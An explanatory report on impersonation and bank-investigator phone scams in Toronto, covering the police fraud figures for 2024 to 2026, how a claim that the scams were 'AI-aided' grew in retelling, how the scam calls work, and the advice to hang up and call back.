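# AI and Impersonation Scams in Toronto: The Police Figures of October 2026

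## What Toronto police said in October 2026

An impersonation scam is a fraud in which the offender poses as a trusted organisation or person to obtain money, goods or information. The caller may claim to work for the victim's bank, for a telephone company, for a government department or for the police. In Toronto, Canada's largest city, detectives describe such scams as the most common fraud they see, and they believe that artificial intelligence (AI) has made the callers more convincing. Det. David Coffey of the Toronto Police Service's Financial Crimes Unit made both points on 28 October 2026 on *Breakfast Television*, a morning programme. So far that year, Coffey said, the service had received around 17,000 fraud reports, one in six of them about impersonation scams, and by mid-October the offenders had stolen more than $50 million. (Amounts are in Canadian dollars unless stated otherwise.)

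The police have not published a figure for how many of these reports involved AI. But within two days, a technology website summarising the interview had described the whole one-in-six share as "AI-aided".

### Basic terms

Coffey describes the calls as social engineering, which means manipulating trust, fear or urgency to get people to act against their own interest, without breaking into a computer system. According to *What is social engineering?*, a guide from the Canadian government's online-safety campaign, Get Cyber Safe, offenders usually claim to be someone the victim knows or trusts, create fear or urgency, and use familiar details to seem credible. Of these tactics, the police attribute mainly the familiar details to AI.

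Phishing is social engineering by message. For example, an email that seems to come from a bank leads the reader to a fake login page, which sends the password to a criminal. The same trick is called smishing when done by text message and vishing when done by phone. Phishing is itself a fraud, but it can also lead to others, since scam callers can later use whatever the victim typed into the fake page.

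Get Cyber Safe's *Spoofing* uses the term broadly, for any email, website, text or call that a criminal disguises as coming from a trusted source. Phone spoofing makes the recipient's screen show a false number or name. In late 2025, Coffey explained in Now Toronto's *Toronto police warn AI is making phone scams harder to spot* that scammers set the call display to match the official number of the company they claim to represent. A victim who dialled that number would reach the real company, so the scammers also give out a second number that they answer themselves.

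The article was prompted by a TikTok video by a man named Jay, who had received a call that seemed to come from his credit card company. The caller knew his birthday, his home address and the last four digits of his card, and asked him to read back a code from a text message, saying the company would use it to refund false charges. But the text was about a purchase. Jay hung up and called the company himself, and while he was on the phone, a $714 charge was attempted and declined for suspected fraud.

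His case is close to what banks and lawyers call an authorised payment, one that the account holder makes or approves, even if deceived into it. Such a payment usually has weaker legal protection than one made without consent. The victims Coffey spoke of in October withdraw their own money, so their transactions count as authorised. Other impersonation scams involve unauthorised transactions. CP24's *Toronto police warn of bank card scam targeting seniors* (2026) describes callers who pose as bank employees, obtain the customer's PIN over the phone and persuade the customer to leave the card in an envelope in the mailbox. The offenders then collect the card and make withdrawals that the customer hasn't approved, although the customer has given them the card and PIN they need to do so.

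The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (CAFC) is the national body that collects fraud reports. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the Ontario Provincial Police and the Competition Bureau run it jointly. In the Government of Canada's *Fraud Prevention Month to bring hidden crime into the spotlight* (2026), officials ask victims to report to both their local police and the national system, so one fraud can appear in both sets of figures.

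### The parts of the statement

The written account of the interview is CityNews' *‘It’s very effective’* (2026). It quotes Coffey's remarks about AI directly but paraphrases his numbers.

The total of about 17,000 reports comes from counting individual cases. Until May 2023, a fraud report in Toronto went to the police division where the victim lived, and nobody at headquarters could say how much fraud the city had. In a podcast interview covered in TRM Labs' *Fighting Fraud on the Frontlines with Toronto Police Det. David Coffey* (2025), Coffey said that a central intake office now receives every report first. Its officers read the reports, call the complainants back, and add up the cases and the losses.

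The Toronto Police Service tells people who received a scam call, but lost no money and gave away no information, to report it to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (CAFC) instead. The police count of 17,000 should therefore consist mainly of reported frauds that at least partly succeeded. The CAFC's *Fraud Trends* (2026) estimates that only 5% to 10% of fraud is reported.

One in six of the 17,000 reports is roughly 2,800. CityNews described these as scams in which suspects present themselves as agents of legitimate organisations. That is narrower than the usual meaning of impersonation and might exclude a caller who pretends to be a grandson in jail. CityNews also wrote that one in six reports are "now" impersonation scams, and it is not clear whether that is the share for the whole year or for recent months. Coffey called impersonation "our number one type of fraud". A one-sixth share could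 rank first if the other reports were spread across many types, but he did not say what those types were or how large.

It is also hard to tell whether impersonation has climbed the ranking. In their earlier figures, the Toronto police used a different category, the confidence scam, for frauds that win the victim's trust. Fanfair, in *Protect Yourself From Fraud*, a police website article about a March 2025 news conference, described it as "befriending a victim", which suggests a gradual process more than a sudden phone call. By late 2025 Coffey was using the term for people who pretend to be bank investigators, police officers, lawyers or charity workers, which sounds very much like the impersonation scams of October 2026. He told Now Toronto that these schemes were second only to credit card fraud, but in the same interview he called them the most prevalent fraud of the previous six months.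 The police have not explained how the two categories overlap, so a move from second place to first could reflect a change in the crimes themselves or in how the police label them.

The national figures do not count impersonation separately, because the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre treats it as a technique used in many kinds of fraud. Its list for the first half of 2026 has separate entries for investment fraud, extortion, bank investigator fraud and others, and offenders pose as someone else in all of them.

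CityNews did not specify whether the $50 million was lost to impersonation scams or to all fraud in the city. The figure almost certainly covers only impersonation scams, because Coffey had put Toronto's total fraud losses for 2025 at $433 million.

"Because of artificial intelligence when they call now they know more about us," Coffey said, giving as examples the victim's name, the victim's bank and perhaps the last four digits of a bank card. This is an experienced investigator's causal claim about why callers are better informed, with no number attached. Nothing in the remarks that CityNews quoted concerns voice cloning (producing synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person), AI-written messages or automated callers. On this account, scammers use AI for research before the call, and a person does the rest. The caller makes the victim panic and then, as Coffey put it, offers himself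 as the answer to the emergency. Coffey's advice addresses this pressure and would have been the same without AI. He advised people to treat urgency as a reason to slow down, to hang up, and to contact the bank or the police independently.

### How the claim changed in retelling

CityNews first linked the one-in-six figure to AI when it reported in its headline that "impersonation scams aided by artificial intelligence" were on the rise. The article itself gave the figure as the share of impersonation scams, without mentioning AI in the count.

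On 30 October the website iPhone in Canada published *Toronto Police Warn AI Scams Now Impersonate Banks and Telcos* (Blake, 2026), which cites CityNews as its source. The body of the article correctly states that impersonation "accounts for about one in six" of the reports. But the page's summary line, the kind of text that search engines and social networks often display under a link, states that one in six of the reports "are AI-aided impersonation scams". Anyone who saw only the preview would think police had counted some 2,800 AI frauds, but no such count exists.

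Coffey speaks as if AI lay behind these calls in general. In late 2025 he told Now Toronto that the various schemes were "all a symptom of the same tactic", with AI used to target people with their own information. If he is right, the summary line's "AI-aided" may fairly describe many of the 2,800. But this is a general belief about how offenders prepare rather than a finding in each file, and a victim on the telephone cannot know how the caller got a card number.

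The FBI included AI figures in its annual internet crime report for the first time in April 2026. Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?* gives these figures as more than 22,000 complaints of AI-assisted fraud in 2025, with losses of over US$893 million. Toronto police have released nothing comparable, and the CAFC's trends for the first half of 2026 have no AI category.

Blake's other additions hold up better. They are accurate about fraud in Toronto, though they don't appear in CityNews' report of the October interview. The first is that the headline and opening sentence name telecom carriers alongside banks. In the summer of 2026, the Toronto Police Service's *Public Advisory, Cellphone Provider Scam* had already warned about callers who pretend to represent a cellphone provider. A week after Blake's article, the police again cautioned the public about scammers posing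 as telecommunications providers, bank employees or technology companies, according to CityNews' *Toronto police halt online scam in progress, prevent $3M loss* (2026). (Rogers, one of the country's large telephone companies, owns CityNews.) Blake also wrote that AI assembles the victim's details from social media, phishing and past data breaches, which matches what the police had said in March.

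### The unit's earlier account of AI

By October 2026, Coffey had been giving versions of this explanation for about a year. Before that, the police hardly mentioned AI. Fanfair's report of the March 2025 news conference, where police presented the city's five most damaging frauds, does not mention it.

By late 2025 Coffey was speaking of "the weaponization, finally, of artificial intelligence". In a February 2026 interview for CP24's *Toronto police warn about rise of scams using AI*, he said reporters had been asking about AI for two or three years, but the unit had not really seen its impact until about halfway through 2025, after which "it took off like a rocket". Offenders were still running the same scams, from romance fraud to false bank investigators, but could tailor them more closely to each victim. He said AI gathers information about a person into a "nice neat little file", from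 which the scammer picks out what is useful, sometimes including the names of family members. He also said, as he had not in October, that people new to fraud can now learn it from websites, so they need less skill to begin.

The police made their broadest claims in March 2026, during Fraud Prevention Month. The Toronto Police Service's *Toronto Police Mark Fraud Prevention Month and Raise Awareness of AI-enabled Scams* warned that AI can replicate voices, generate realistic messages and collect personal data, and referred to "new, more sophisticated schemes". Coffey was more careful at a news conference on 11 March. According to Fanfair's *Be Aware of AI-Powered Fraud*, he said that AI "is not creating entirely new scams" but makes existing ones far more convincing. He added that much of the information comes from past data breaches, phishing and public sources.

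The last remark complicates the explanation he gave in October. Coffey's unit reads the reports and speaks to the victims, so it is well placed to notice that callers know more than they used to. Attributing this to AI is an inference, and breaches or phishing could account for some of the same knowledge. People don't tend to post the last four digits of their bank cards on social media, but a criminal who has bought or stolen a customer list can read them out. The cellphone advisory also suggests that callers can get such details without AI. According to the Toronto Police Service, the caller in that scam often knows all of the victim's account and billing information, and the complaints go back to October 2021, more than three years before the unit noticed any real effect from AI. AI could plausibly add speed, by matching a leaked card number to a name, an employer and a set of relatives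 much faster than a person could.

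## What the fraud figures show

CityNews reported in October 2026 that impersonation scams were increasing. By then the Toronto police had received more fraud reports of all kinds than in the whole of 2025, but they have not released year-by-year figures for impersonation scams alone. The best available comparison suggests that losses from these scams are rising by about a quarter in 2026, while another, also based on police figures, suggests a fall of about a third.

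### Toronto's totals

| Year | Fraud reports | Losses | Average loss per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16,743 | $368.6 million | about $22,000 |
| 2025 | about 16,300 | $433 million | about $26,600 |
| 2026, to October | about 17,000 | no total published | unknown |

The 2024 figures come from Fanfair's report of a police news conference, and Coffey gave the 2025 figures to CP24. CP24's *Nearly $400 million was lost to scams in Toronto last year*, which covers the same police announcement, gives a slightly different 2024 count of "over 17,000" reports. Depending on which count is right, reports fell by about 3% or 4% in 2025.

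The national rate of police-reported fraud also fell in 2025, by 4% to 492 incidents per 100,000 people, according to Statistics Canada's *Police-reported crime statistics in Canada, 2025* (2026). It was still 61% higher than in 2015. Toronto's losses, however, rose by 17%. Coffey told CP24 that the costliest scams are usually long-running ones, such as romance and investment scams, so a fairly small number of them can raise total losses even in a year with fewer reports.

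The number of reports itself jumped in 2026. It isn't clear whether the count of 17,000 ends in mid-October, like the loss figure, or on 28 October, the date of the interview. At the same pace, the year would end with about 20,600 reports if the count covers the 301 days to 28 October, or about 21,500 if it covers the 288 days to 15 October. That would be 26% to 32% more than in 2025. "Surge" is a fair description if it refers to reports of fraud in general.

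### What the $50 million covers

The $50 million must be the loss from impersonation scams alone, not from all fraud in the city. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since neither Coffey nor CityNews stated it. At the 2025 rate, victims in Toronto would have lost about $340 million to all fraud by mid-October. If the total were only $50 million, losses would have dropped by 85% while reports rose by more than a quarter, and the average loss would have fallen from $26,600 to about $2,900. Coffey mentioned no such drop, and he would hardly have called the crime devastating if there had been one.

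On that reading, the average loss can be worked out as follows:

- One sixth of 17,000 reports is about 2,800.
- $50 million divided by 2,800 reports is between $17,600 and $17,900, and the unrounded count of 2,833 gives the lower figure.

The result is approximate, because "one in six" could be a rounding of anything from about 15% to 18%. That range would put the number of reports between 2,600 and 3,100 and the average loss between roughly $16,000 and $19,000. The average is probably also well above what a typical victim loses, because a few very large losses pull it up. In the survey behind Statistics Canada's *Self-reported fraud in Canada, 2019*, people who had lost money to fraud of any kind lost just over $5,000 on average, but the median loss was about $600.

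Impersonation may be the most common type of fraud that Toronto police see, but the $17,600 lost per case is well below the 2025 average of $26,600 for all fraud in the city.

### Whether impersonation losses rose

The police had not previously published a loss figure under the name "impersonation scams". In March 2026 the Toronto Police Service gave two figures that might serve as a baseline. Confidence scams cost about $35 million in 2024 and nearly $50 million in 2025. Together with "similar offences such as identity theft and personation", they cost about $41 million in 2024 and an estimated $98 million in 2025. (Personation is the legal term for passing oneself off as another person.)

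Losses of $50 million by mid-October imply about $63 million for the whole of 2026.

| Earlier category | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 at the current pace | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scams only | $35 million | $50 million | $63 million | up 27% |
| With identity theft and personation | $41 million | $98 million | $63 million | down 35% |

Confidence scams are probably the better comparison, because Coffey had used that term for much the same kinds of callers. In identity theft, by contrast, the offender usually uses the victim's details to pose as the victim, for example to open an account, and may never speak to the victim. A count of people posing as bank employees would leave out most of those cases.

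The police figures for the broader category are also inconsistent. According to CP24, the police said at a March 2025 news conference that confidence scams cost $34.5 million in 2024 and identity theft cost $16.4 million, a total of $50.9 million. A year later, they put 2024 losses for those two categories plus personation at only $41 million. They must have defined the categories differently the second time, so some of the jump from $41 million to $98 million may come from the new definitions rather than from more crime. Starting from $50.9 million, losses would still have almost doubled.

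For 2024 and 2025, the police broke down fraud losses by type but not the number of reports, so there is no earlier share to compare with "one in six". If the share was also one in six in 2025, the police received about 2,700 impersonation reports that year and are on course for 3,400 to 3,600 in 2026, which would mean that impersonation reports grew only as fast as fraud reports overall. If the share was smaller in 2025, impersonation reports grew faster than that.

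### The national figures

The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's national figures provide a partial check. The closest category is bank investigator fraud, in which the caller claims to be investigating a crime against the victim's account. The Centre counted $28.6 million in losses from this fraud in the first half of 2026, compared with $37.4 million in all of 2025. At that pace, losses for 2026 would total about $57 million, about 50% more than in 2025.

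Total fraud losses, by contrast, were running at about their 2025 pace. Canadians reported about $351 million in losses to the centre in the first half of 2026, almost exactly half of the $704 million the Government of Canada gave for 2025. Investment fraud, the largest category, was down about 20% from its 2025 pace. Losses grew in bank investigator fraud, extortion, and spear phishing, where a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive to get a business to send money. In all three, offenders often pose as someone the victim trusts or obeys, so the national figures fit Coffey's account of impersonation as a growing problem.

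These totals can change substantially after publication. In January 2026 the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (2026) put spear phishing losses for 2025 at more than $43 million, and by February the figure was $67.9 million. The total for the first half of 2026 may also rise as staff process more reports.

The national and local figures can't be added or subtracted. Toronto's $433 million in 2025 equals about 60% of the centre's national total, although fewer than one in ten Canadians live in the city. The centre evidently never hears of many losses that victims report to the police. Assuming they were spread evenly, Toronto's impersonation losses for the first half of 2026 were about $31 million, more than the centre counted for bank investigator fraud in all of Canada. The Toronto category is broader, but the comparison also suggests that the national figure is far too low.

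#### Two totals for the same year

The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre has published two figures for bank investigator fraud in 2025. *Top 10 frauds in 2025*, published in February 2026, put losses from "fraud investigator" scams at $28.3 million. The later half-year report gave $37.4 million for "bank investigator fraud". If the lower figure is used as the baseline, losses in 2026 would be on course to double.

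The centre has not explained the difference. Only the investigator category grew substantially, by about a third. The 2025 totals for extortion and recovery fraud were the same in both publications, and the total for spear phishing, which the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (2026) put at just over $68 million in May, hardly changed after February. Late reports could explain the increase, as they may have done for spear phishing in January, but they would probably have raised the other totals too. One or two very large cases could also explain it, but a change in what the category includes seems more likely.

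The published definitions became broader. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *2024 Annual Statistical Report* defines a bank investigator scam as one in which the caller claims to be from the victim's own financial institution. In a July 2026 bulletin, the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (2026) used the joint heading "Fraud/Bank Investigator Fraud" and included callers who claim to represent a major credit card provider or another well-known business. The half-year report also includes false police officers. The centre was changing its computer systems at about the same time. On its open dataset page, the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (2023) attributed the delay in data for the last quarter of 2025 to this change. Staff may have moved cases from other categories into this one, although no public document confirms this.

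If so, $37.4 million is the right baseline for 2026, because both figures come from the same report and presumably use the same definition.

#### Fewer reports, larger losses

The centre's annual tables show a longer trend in the same fraud.

| Year | Reports | Victims | Losses | Loss per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,189 | 956 | $6.7 million | about $7,000 |
| 2024 | 2,770 | 1,456 | $16.4 million | about $11,300 |
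| 2025 (February figures) | 2,167 | 1,137 | $28.3 million | about $24,900 |

The 2022 figures come from a Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre bulletin, and the 2024 figures from the Centre's *Fraud Prevention Month 2025* (2025). Over three years the number of reports fell by almost half, while the average victim's loss more than tripled. There are at least three possible explanations, one of which is that AI made callers more convincing.

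The centre's statistics include only reports that staff have reviewed, according to its 2024 statistical report. The centre logged 108,878 reports in 2024 and had processed 50,676 of them, or 47%, by the end of January 2025. It also gives priority to "high value and high impact frauds". A backlog of mainly small cases lowers the number of reports counted and raises the average loss, even if the amount of crime stays the same.

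The other explanation is a higher daily limit on e-transfers, which send money directly from one bank account to another. Canadian financial institutions were able to offer this limit to individual customers in May 2024. At that time, the centre noticed a "new twist" on bank investigator scams, in which criminals took advantage of the higher limit and victims lost more. This was about a year before Coffey's unit began to see an effect from AI.

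The Government of Canada's news release *Fraud Prevention Month to focus on impersonation fraud* (February 2025) had already called impersonation one of the fastest growing forms of fraud. AI did not start this trend, though it may have sped it up in 2025 and 2026.

### Under-reporting

The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's estimate of 5% to 10% refers to reports made to the centre itself. The Auditor General of Canada's *Combatting Cybercrime* (2024) describes it as the share of cybercrimes reported there, and the centre's bulletin on 2022 describes it as the share of victims who file a report with the centre. Neither document includes a calculation. An older bulletin from the centre, *What To Do If You're A Victim*, gave an estimate of under 5%, but only for mass marketing fraud, which reaches people through channels such as telephone, mail and the internet.

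News reports often misstate this as the share of fraud that people report to any authority. In 2019, Statistics Canada asked fraud victims whom they had told about the most serious fraud they had experienced in the previous five years. It found that 7% had told the centre, which fits its estimate well, 11% had told the police, and 65% had told their bank or credit card company. A quarter had told nobody. Banks therefore know about far more fraud than the police do.

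More recent polls produce very different reporting rates. In a Leger poll covered in CFJC Today's *A quarter of Canadians have been victims of fraud or extortion*, about half of victims said they had reported the crime to the police or other authorities. The Angus Reid Institute's *Crime in Canada* found that 30% of Canadians had lost money or information to an online or phone scam in two years. That is about ten million adults, while the centre received some 220,000 reports in 2024 and 2025 combined, or about 2% of that number. These rates depend heavily on whether a stolen password counts as a fraud and whether a call to the bank counts as a report.

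#### Why losses can't simply be multiplied

In March 2025 Coffey said he believed the actual numbers were 10 to 20 times higher than reported. This is another way of stating the estimate that 5% to 10% of frauds are reported. It may be reasonable for the number of frauds, but it exaggerates the money lost, because people are much more likely to report a large loss. In the Statistics Canada survey, 8% of victims who lost nothing went to the police, compared with about 35% of those who lost $10,000 or more.

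Multiplying Toronto's $433 million by 10 to 20 probably overstates the city's losses. It would give $4.3 billion to $8.7 billion for a single year, while survey respondents across all of Canada lost about $16.3 billion over five years, or $3.3 billion a year. The survey left out businesses, money that victims got back, and all but each person's most serious fraud, and losses have grown since, but these differences seem unlikely to explain how one city could now lose more each year than the whole country did then.

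The average reported loss in impersonation scams is about $17,600, so the reporting rate for large losses is a better guide to how many victims go to the police. If about a third do, the true loss would be around three times the reported $50 million. This estimate is rough because the survey predates the recent scams and covers every kind of fraud.

#### How a change in reporting can look like a change in crime

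When so few victims report fraud, a small change in the share who do has a large effect on the count. Suppose one fraud victim in ten went to the Toronto police in 2025. The 16,300 reports would then represent 163,000 frauds. If the number of frauds stayed the same in 2026 but the reporting rate rose from 10% to 13%, the police would receive about 21,200 reports, which would account for the whole projected increase.

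Reporting may have increased. In November 2025 the RCMP launched a national online system for reporting fraud and cybercrime. Daldalian explains in *New national online portal launched to report cyber-fraud* that it was partly a response to under-reporting and was meant to make reports easier to file. The system would affect the national figures most directly, but the centre also advises victims to contact their local police. Coffey's unit has been warning the public about AI and impersonation since late 2025, and people who have seen these warnings may be quicker to recognise and report a fraud. In the 2019 survey, 21% of victims aged 75 and older went to the police, about twice the overall rate, so if scammers began targeting more older people, reports would rise even with the same number of scams.

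Statistics Canada says that factors such as public awareness, reporting behaviour and police practices can affect police figures, and advises reading the figures alongside other sources. For Toronto in 2026, the most useful addition would be the total loss from all fraud, which would give the average loss per report. People with small losses are the least likely to report, so a rise caused mainly by better reporting should add many small cases and pull the average below the $26,600 of 2025. If the average holds steady or goes up while reports increase by a quarter, more crime is the likelier explanation.

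## The false bank investigator

In bank investigator fraud, the caller shows that he knows things about the victim, reports a crime on the victim's account and offers to help stop it before he asks for anything. He may then ask for a transfer, a code or the bank card itself, but the conversation before that is much the same in most of the cases Canadian police describe.

### Personal details as proof of identity

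Toronto police warned in April 2025 that the number shown on the victim's phone often matches the one on the back of their bank card, according to iPhone in Canada's *Police Warn of Bold Phone Scam Hitting Seniors in the GTA* (2025). The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's public guide *Bank investigator* describes calls that open with a recorded message about fraudulent transactions. Scammers may also time their calls deliberately. The Centre's *CAFC Bulletin* describes early-morning calls to landlines about a charge supposedly made in the middle of the night, when the customer was probably asleep and could easily believe it was theft.

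The caller then recites personal details, which may include the victim's date of birth, address, Social Insurance Number or debit card information, according to RED FM's *Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre warns of rise in “bank investigator” scam* (2026). Jay, the TikTok user, told his viewers that such details had made him think his call was "legit", Now Toronto reported.

Kimberly Liew of Toronto also concluded in August 2025 that her caller worked for her bank, TD, and she lost $32,000. The caller knew her recent transactions and the people on her e-transfer list, and the call display showed TD. She remembered thinking, "Only a TD employee would have this kind of information" (CP24, *Nearly 100 Ontarians fall victim to ‘bank investigator scam’*, 2025). Liew knew the bank well because her sister, brother and father had all worked there.

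Her reasoning would be sound if scammers rarely had such information. Suppose that a real bank employee always knows the last four digits of a customer's card. If only one scammer in twenty knows them, hearing the right digits multiplies the odds that the call is genuine by 20. If four in five scammers know them, it multiplies those odds by only 1.25, which is almost no evidence. These proportions are invented, as nobody has measured the real ones. Coffey made the same point to Now Toronto, saying that scammers now come to people with their own information, "so it can no longer be used to convince us".

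Scammers often read out the first four to six digits of a card, but these prove little. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre explains that they identify the bank that issued the card. Most cards from the same bank begin with the same digits, so the caller only needs to know where the victim banks.

Scammers also exploit people's trust in banks. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, identifies trust in authority as one of two main technical factors that lead older people to respond to fraud, and reports that official names and logos increase that trust. The review concerns online fraud, but a bank's name on a call display probably has a similar effect. A speaker on GovNet's *FRAUD FOCUS PODCAST* described fraudsters who play a recording of ringing phones so that they seem to be calling from a call centre.

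### Fear and reassurance

The caller then describes a made-up crime. Jay's caller listed large purchases at Amazon, eBay and Air Canada. Liew's caller said that criminals had used her cards in a skimmer, a device that copies card data, and that the bank had to replace the cards.

Coffey believes victims comply mainly because of the fear this causes. He told CP24 that scammers want the brain in "fight or flight mode", "because then they've got you". Carter (2023), however, analysed the language used by fraudsters and victims in telephone frauds and concluded in *Confirm Not Command* that the fraudsters gain and keep compliance without alarming the victim.

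The two accounts are compatible if the victim is frightened for her money but at ease with the caller. The wording of the Toronto calls supports this reading. Liew's caller said he wanted to verify whether some charges were hers, and other callers ask victims to "confirm" a password or PIN. A customer asked to confirm something may feel that she is checking the bank's records, when she is giving the caller information he lacks.

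Being on the phone adds to the pressure. Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, point out that someone who receives a suspicious email can leave it for later and look for signs of deception, while someone on a call has to respond in real time. This would explain why urgency works so well in phone scams, though their study did not measure the effect of urgency.

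The caller then plays the rescuer. *The Liminality of Fraud* (Harding, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this role as that of a "capable guardian", someone who seems knowledgeable and leads another person through an unfamiliar process. Few customers know how a bank investigates fraud, so an odd step, such as moving money to protect it, can pass for normal procedure. The researchers, some of whom have first-hand experience of committing fraud, developed the theory mainly from romance and invoice fraud. They mention the false bank call only as an example, so the theory is a plausible explanation of these calls that still needs testing on them.

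### Secrecy and false confirmation

The caller now has to keep the victim away from anyone who might recognise the scam. The caller may ask the victim to keep the investigation confidential, a request that the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre lists as a sign of fraud, or may stay on the line, sometimes for hours. Coffey told CP24 that scammers know they will lose a victim who hangs up, because the victim will start thinking and tell somebody.

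Bank staff could expose the scam when the victim goes to a branch for cash. The Canadian Bankers Association told CP24 (2023) that scammers often coach victims to mislead the bank about why they are withdrawing money. It was commenting on the grandparent scam, in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, but a false investigator who has already asked for secrecy can easily do the same. TD tells customers that it would never instruct them to lie or keep a secret.

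Some groups also supply false confirmation of their story. The Vancouver Police Department (2026) described a case in which one scammer posed as a bank investigator and a second contacted the victim as Alison Laurin, a real deputy chief of the Vancouver police. Both used forged phone numbers. The Ottawa Police Service's *Warning* (2025) told residents about emails from people falsely claiming to be Ottawa police investigators. Ontario Provincial Police described a recent case involving a fake "verification website" in Quinte News' *OPP warning of increase in bank investigator frauds* (2026).

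Scammers also pose as the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre. The centre warned about this in July 2024 and again in July 2026, when it was still seeing an increase. A false bank investigator may claim to be working with the centre and send a letter with its logo and a contact number that reaches the scammers.

People tend to believe a claim more readily when two separate sources support it. In these cases the bank employee, the police officer and the letter all come from the same group, so they count as one source. But a victim who has spoken to "the police" may feel that she has checked the story.

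Not all callers rely on reassurance. According to the centre's guide, some threaten victims with arrest if they don't cooperate.

### How the money leaves

#### Transfers and cash

The caller may ask the victim to move money to a "safe" account, or to send some of it to help catch the thieves. In one version, the scammer first gets remote access to the victim's computer and appears to deposit money in the victim's account. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre explains that this money comes from the victim's own savings or line of credit. The victim then sends it on, believing it belongs to the bank. If it came from a line of credit, even someone with little cash can end up with a large debt.

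The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Bank Investigator* (2024) describes a version that looks even safer because victims send the money to themselves. The caller tells the victim to raise the daily e-transfer limit to $10,000 and send an e-transfer to the victim's own cellphone number. Unless the recipient has set up automatic deposit, an e-transfer arrives as a message with a link for depositing the money, and a scammer who obtains the link and any security answer may be able to claim the money first. The centre recommends automatic deposit as an extra layer of security.

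Other victims withdraw cash. Napanee Today reported a variation in which the caller sends the victim to the bank and then to local shops to buy gift cards, stays on the phone throughout, and asks for the card numbers and redemption codes. Some callers direct victims to cryptocurrency machines instead. Coffey has described older people putting money into these machines in variety stores with the scammer still on the line.

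#### Codes

Many banks send a one-time code by text or email when someone logs in or makes a large payment. A scammer who already has the victim's card number and password may need only this code. He tells the victim that the code will confirm their identity or, as in Jay's case, release a refund.

The code can give access to more than one account. In the case with the fake verification website, the scammers got into the victim's financial and electronic accounts, changed the email settings and made large credit card purchases. The police did not explain the change to the email settings, but it could have kept the bank's alerts from reaching the victim.

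#### Cards

In many of the Toronto cases, the scammers want the card itself. CityNews' *Toronto police warn of surge in ‘bank investigator’ telephone scams* (2025) describes how the caller obtains the PIN, tells the victim to put the cards in an envelope for "further investigation", and books a driver through a ride-share app's parcel service. The driver, who does not know what the envelope contains, leaves it somewhere like a gas station or street corner, where an accomplice picks it up. The scammers then use the cards until the bank suspends the account or the victim notices.

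On 1 October 2025, police allege, a man posing as a bank employee called a resident near Cosburn and Pape avenues, sent a courier for the resident's credit card and used it to buy $11,000 worth of jewellery in Mississauga, a neighbouring city. Two days later, a similar call to a resident near The East Mall led to another $14,000 in jewellery purchases. CityNews' *Fraud suspect allegedly posed as bank employee, bought $25K of jewellery* (2026) reported that police were looking for a 20-year-old man from Montreal. They had arrested him by late March, according to CityNews' *Man facing 16 fraud-related charges in credit card scam* (2026).

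CityNews' *Elderly Toronto victim scammed out of $4,000 in credit card pickup fraud* (2026) reports that on 29 December 2025, a man claiming to be a credit investigator told an elderly Toronto resident to cut up a credit card and give the pieces to a ride-share courier for "verification". A driver collected them, and the victim soon found about $4,000 in unauthorised transactions. A cut-up card can still work if its chip is intact, though the victim may think that cutting it up is a real security measure that makes it unusable. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre warns that scammers may tell victims to cut around the chip. Halton Regional Police Service's *Caught On Tape* describes a suspect who used a victim's cut-up debit card in several shops west of Toronto.

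Callers may also tell victims not to use their cards, according to the Waterloo Regional Police. This sounds like sensible advice after a theft, but it also leaves victims with no reason to look for a missing card or wonder why it no longer works.

In the mailbox version, no courier comes to the door. Toronto police advised people in December 2026 never to leave bank cards in a mailbox for collection, but the method was at least two and a half years old by then. The Toronto Police Service's *Public Advisory, Bank Card Scam* (2024) described callers who told older residents that their cards had expired and that someone would collect them from the mailbox. Callers don't always claim to be from a bank. Some of those in the advisory said they worked for phone or utility companies, and in January 2024 a false police officer persuaded an elderly Toronto couple to hand their cards to couriers. The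 scammers charged about $13,000 to the cards, according to CTV News' *2 suspects sought after allegedly impersonating police officer*.

### Where the personal details come from

Data breaches are the most obvious source. A single breach may expose customers' names, addresses, birth dates and partial card numbers. Coffey told CP24 that he would challenge anyone who claimed never to have lost information in a breach.

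Phishing can give a scammer information that a breach does not, such as a current password. The scammer still needs the bank's one-time code, and a phone call is a good way to get it.

Public profiles are better for personal background, such as birthdays, relatives and employers.

None of this easily explains Liew's case. A public profile would not show her recent transactions or e-transfer contacts, and a shop's customer records would not normally include them. Most likely, someone had already gotten into her online banking, perhaps with a stolen password. Someone may instead have had access to the bank's own records. CP24 did not report how the caller got the information.

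Scammers also get personal information from earlier frauds. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre warns that they return to people who have already lost money and offer to recover it for a fee, sometimes posing as the centre. Harding and colleagues argue that some organised criminals value personal data more than an immediate payment, because they can use it to take out loans, buy goods or commit more fraud. A call in which the victim loses no money may therefore still be useful to the caller. Coffey advises people who receive such a call to tell their bank and ask a credit agency to flag their file, since the call shows that someone has their information.

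### Hanging up and calling back

The standard advice, to hang up and call a number found independently, spares customers from having to judge whether the caller is genuine. If the call was real, they lose only a few minutes. A scammer may have a flawless voice, the right card digits and a forged number on the display, but none of these affects who answers when the customer dials the bank, so the advice works equally well however convincing the imitation is.

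Other ways of testing a caller are less reliable. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, a study from Hong Kong, describes a man who told a supposed lottery official that a real lottery would already have his name and identity card number. This test would have failed against a caller who knew both. Another participant hung up on someone claiming to be from the government, for fear of revealing something by staying on the line.

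Calling back can still fail, most simply when the scammer supplies the number. Jay's caller told him to call a number with a Toronto area code, 647, if they were cut off. Jay noticed that it looked like a personal number, but a scammer could just as easily have given him a toll-free one.

On some landlines, the connection can stay open for a while after the person who received the call hangs up. The scammer can stay on the line, play a dial tone and answer when the victim tries to call the bank. It is therefore safer to use a different phone or wait ten minutes before dialling, as the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre advises.

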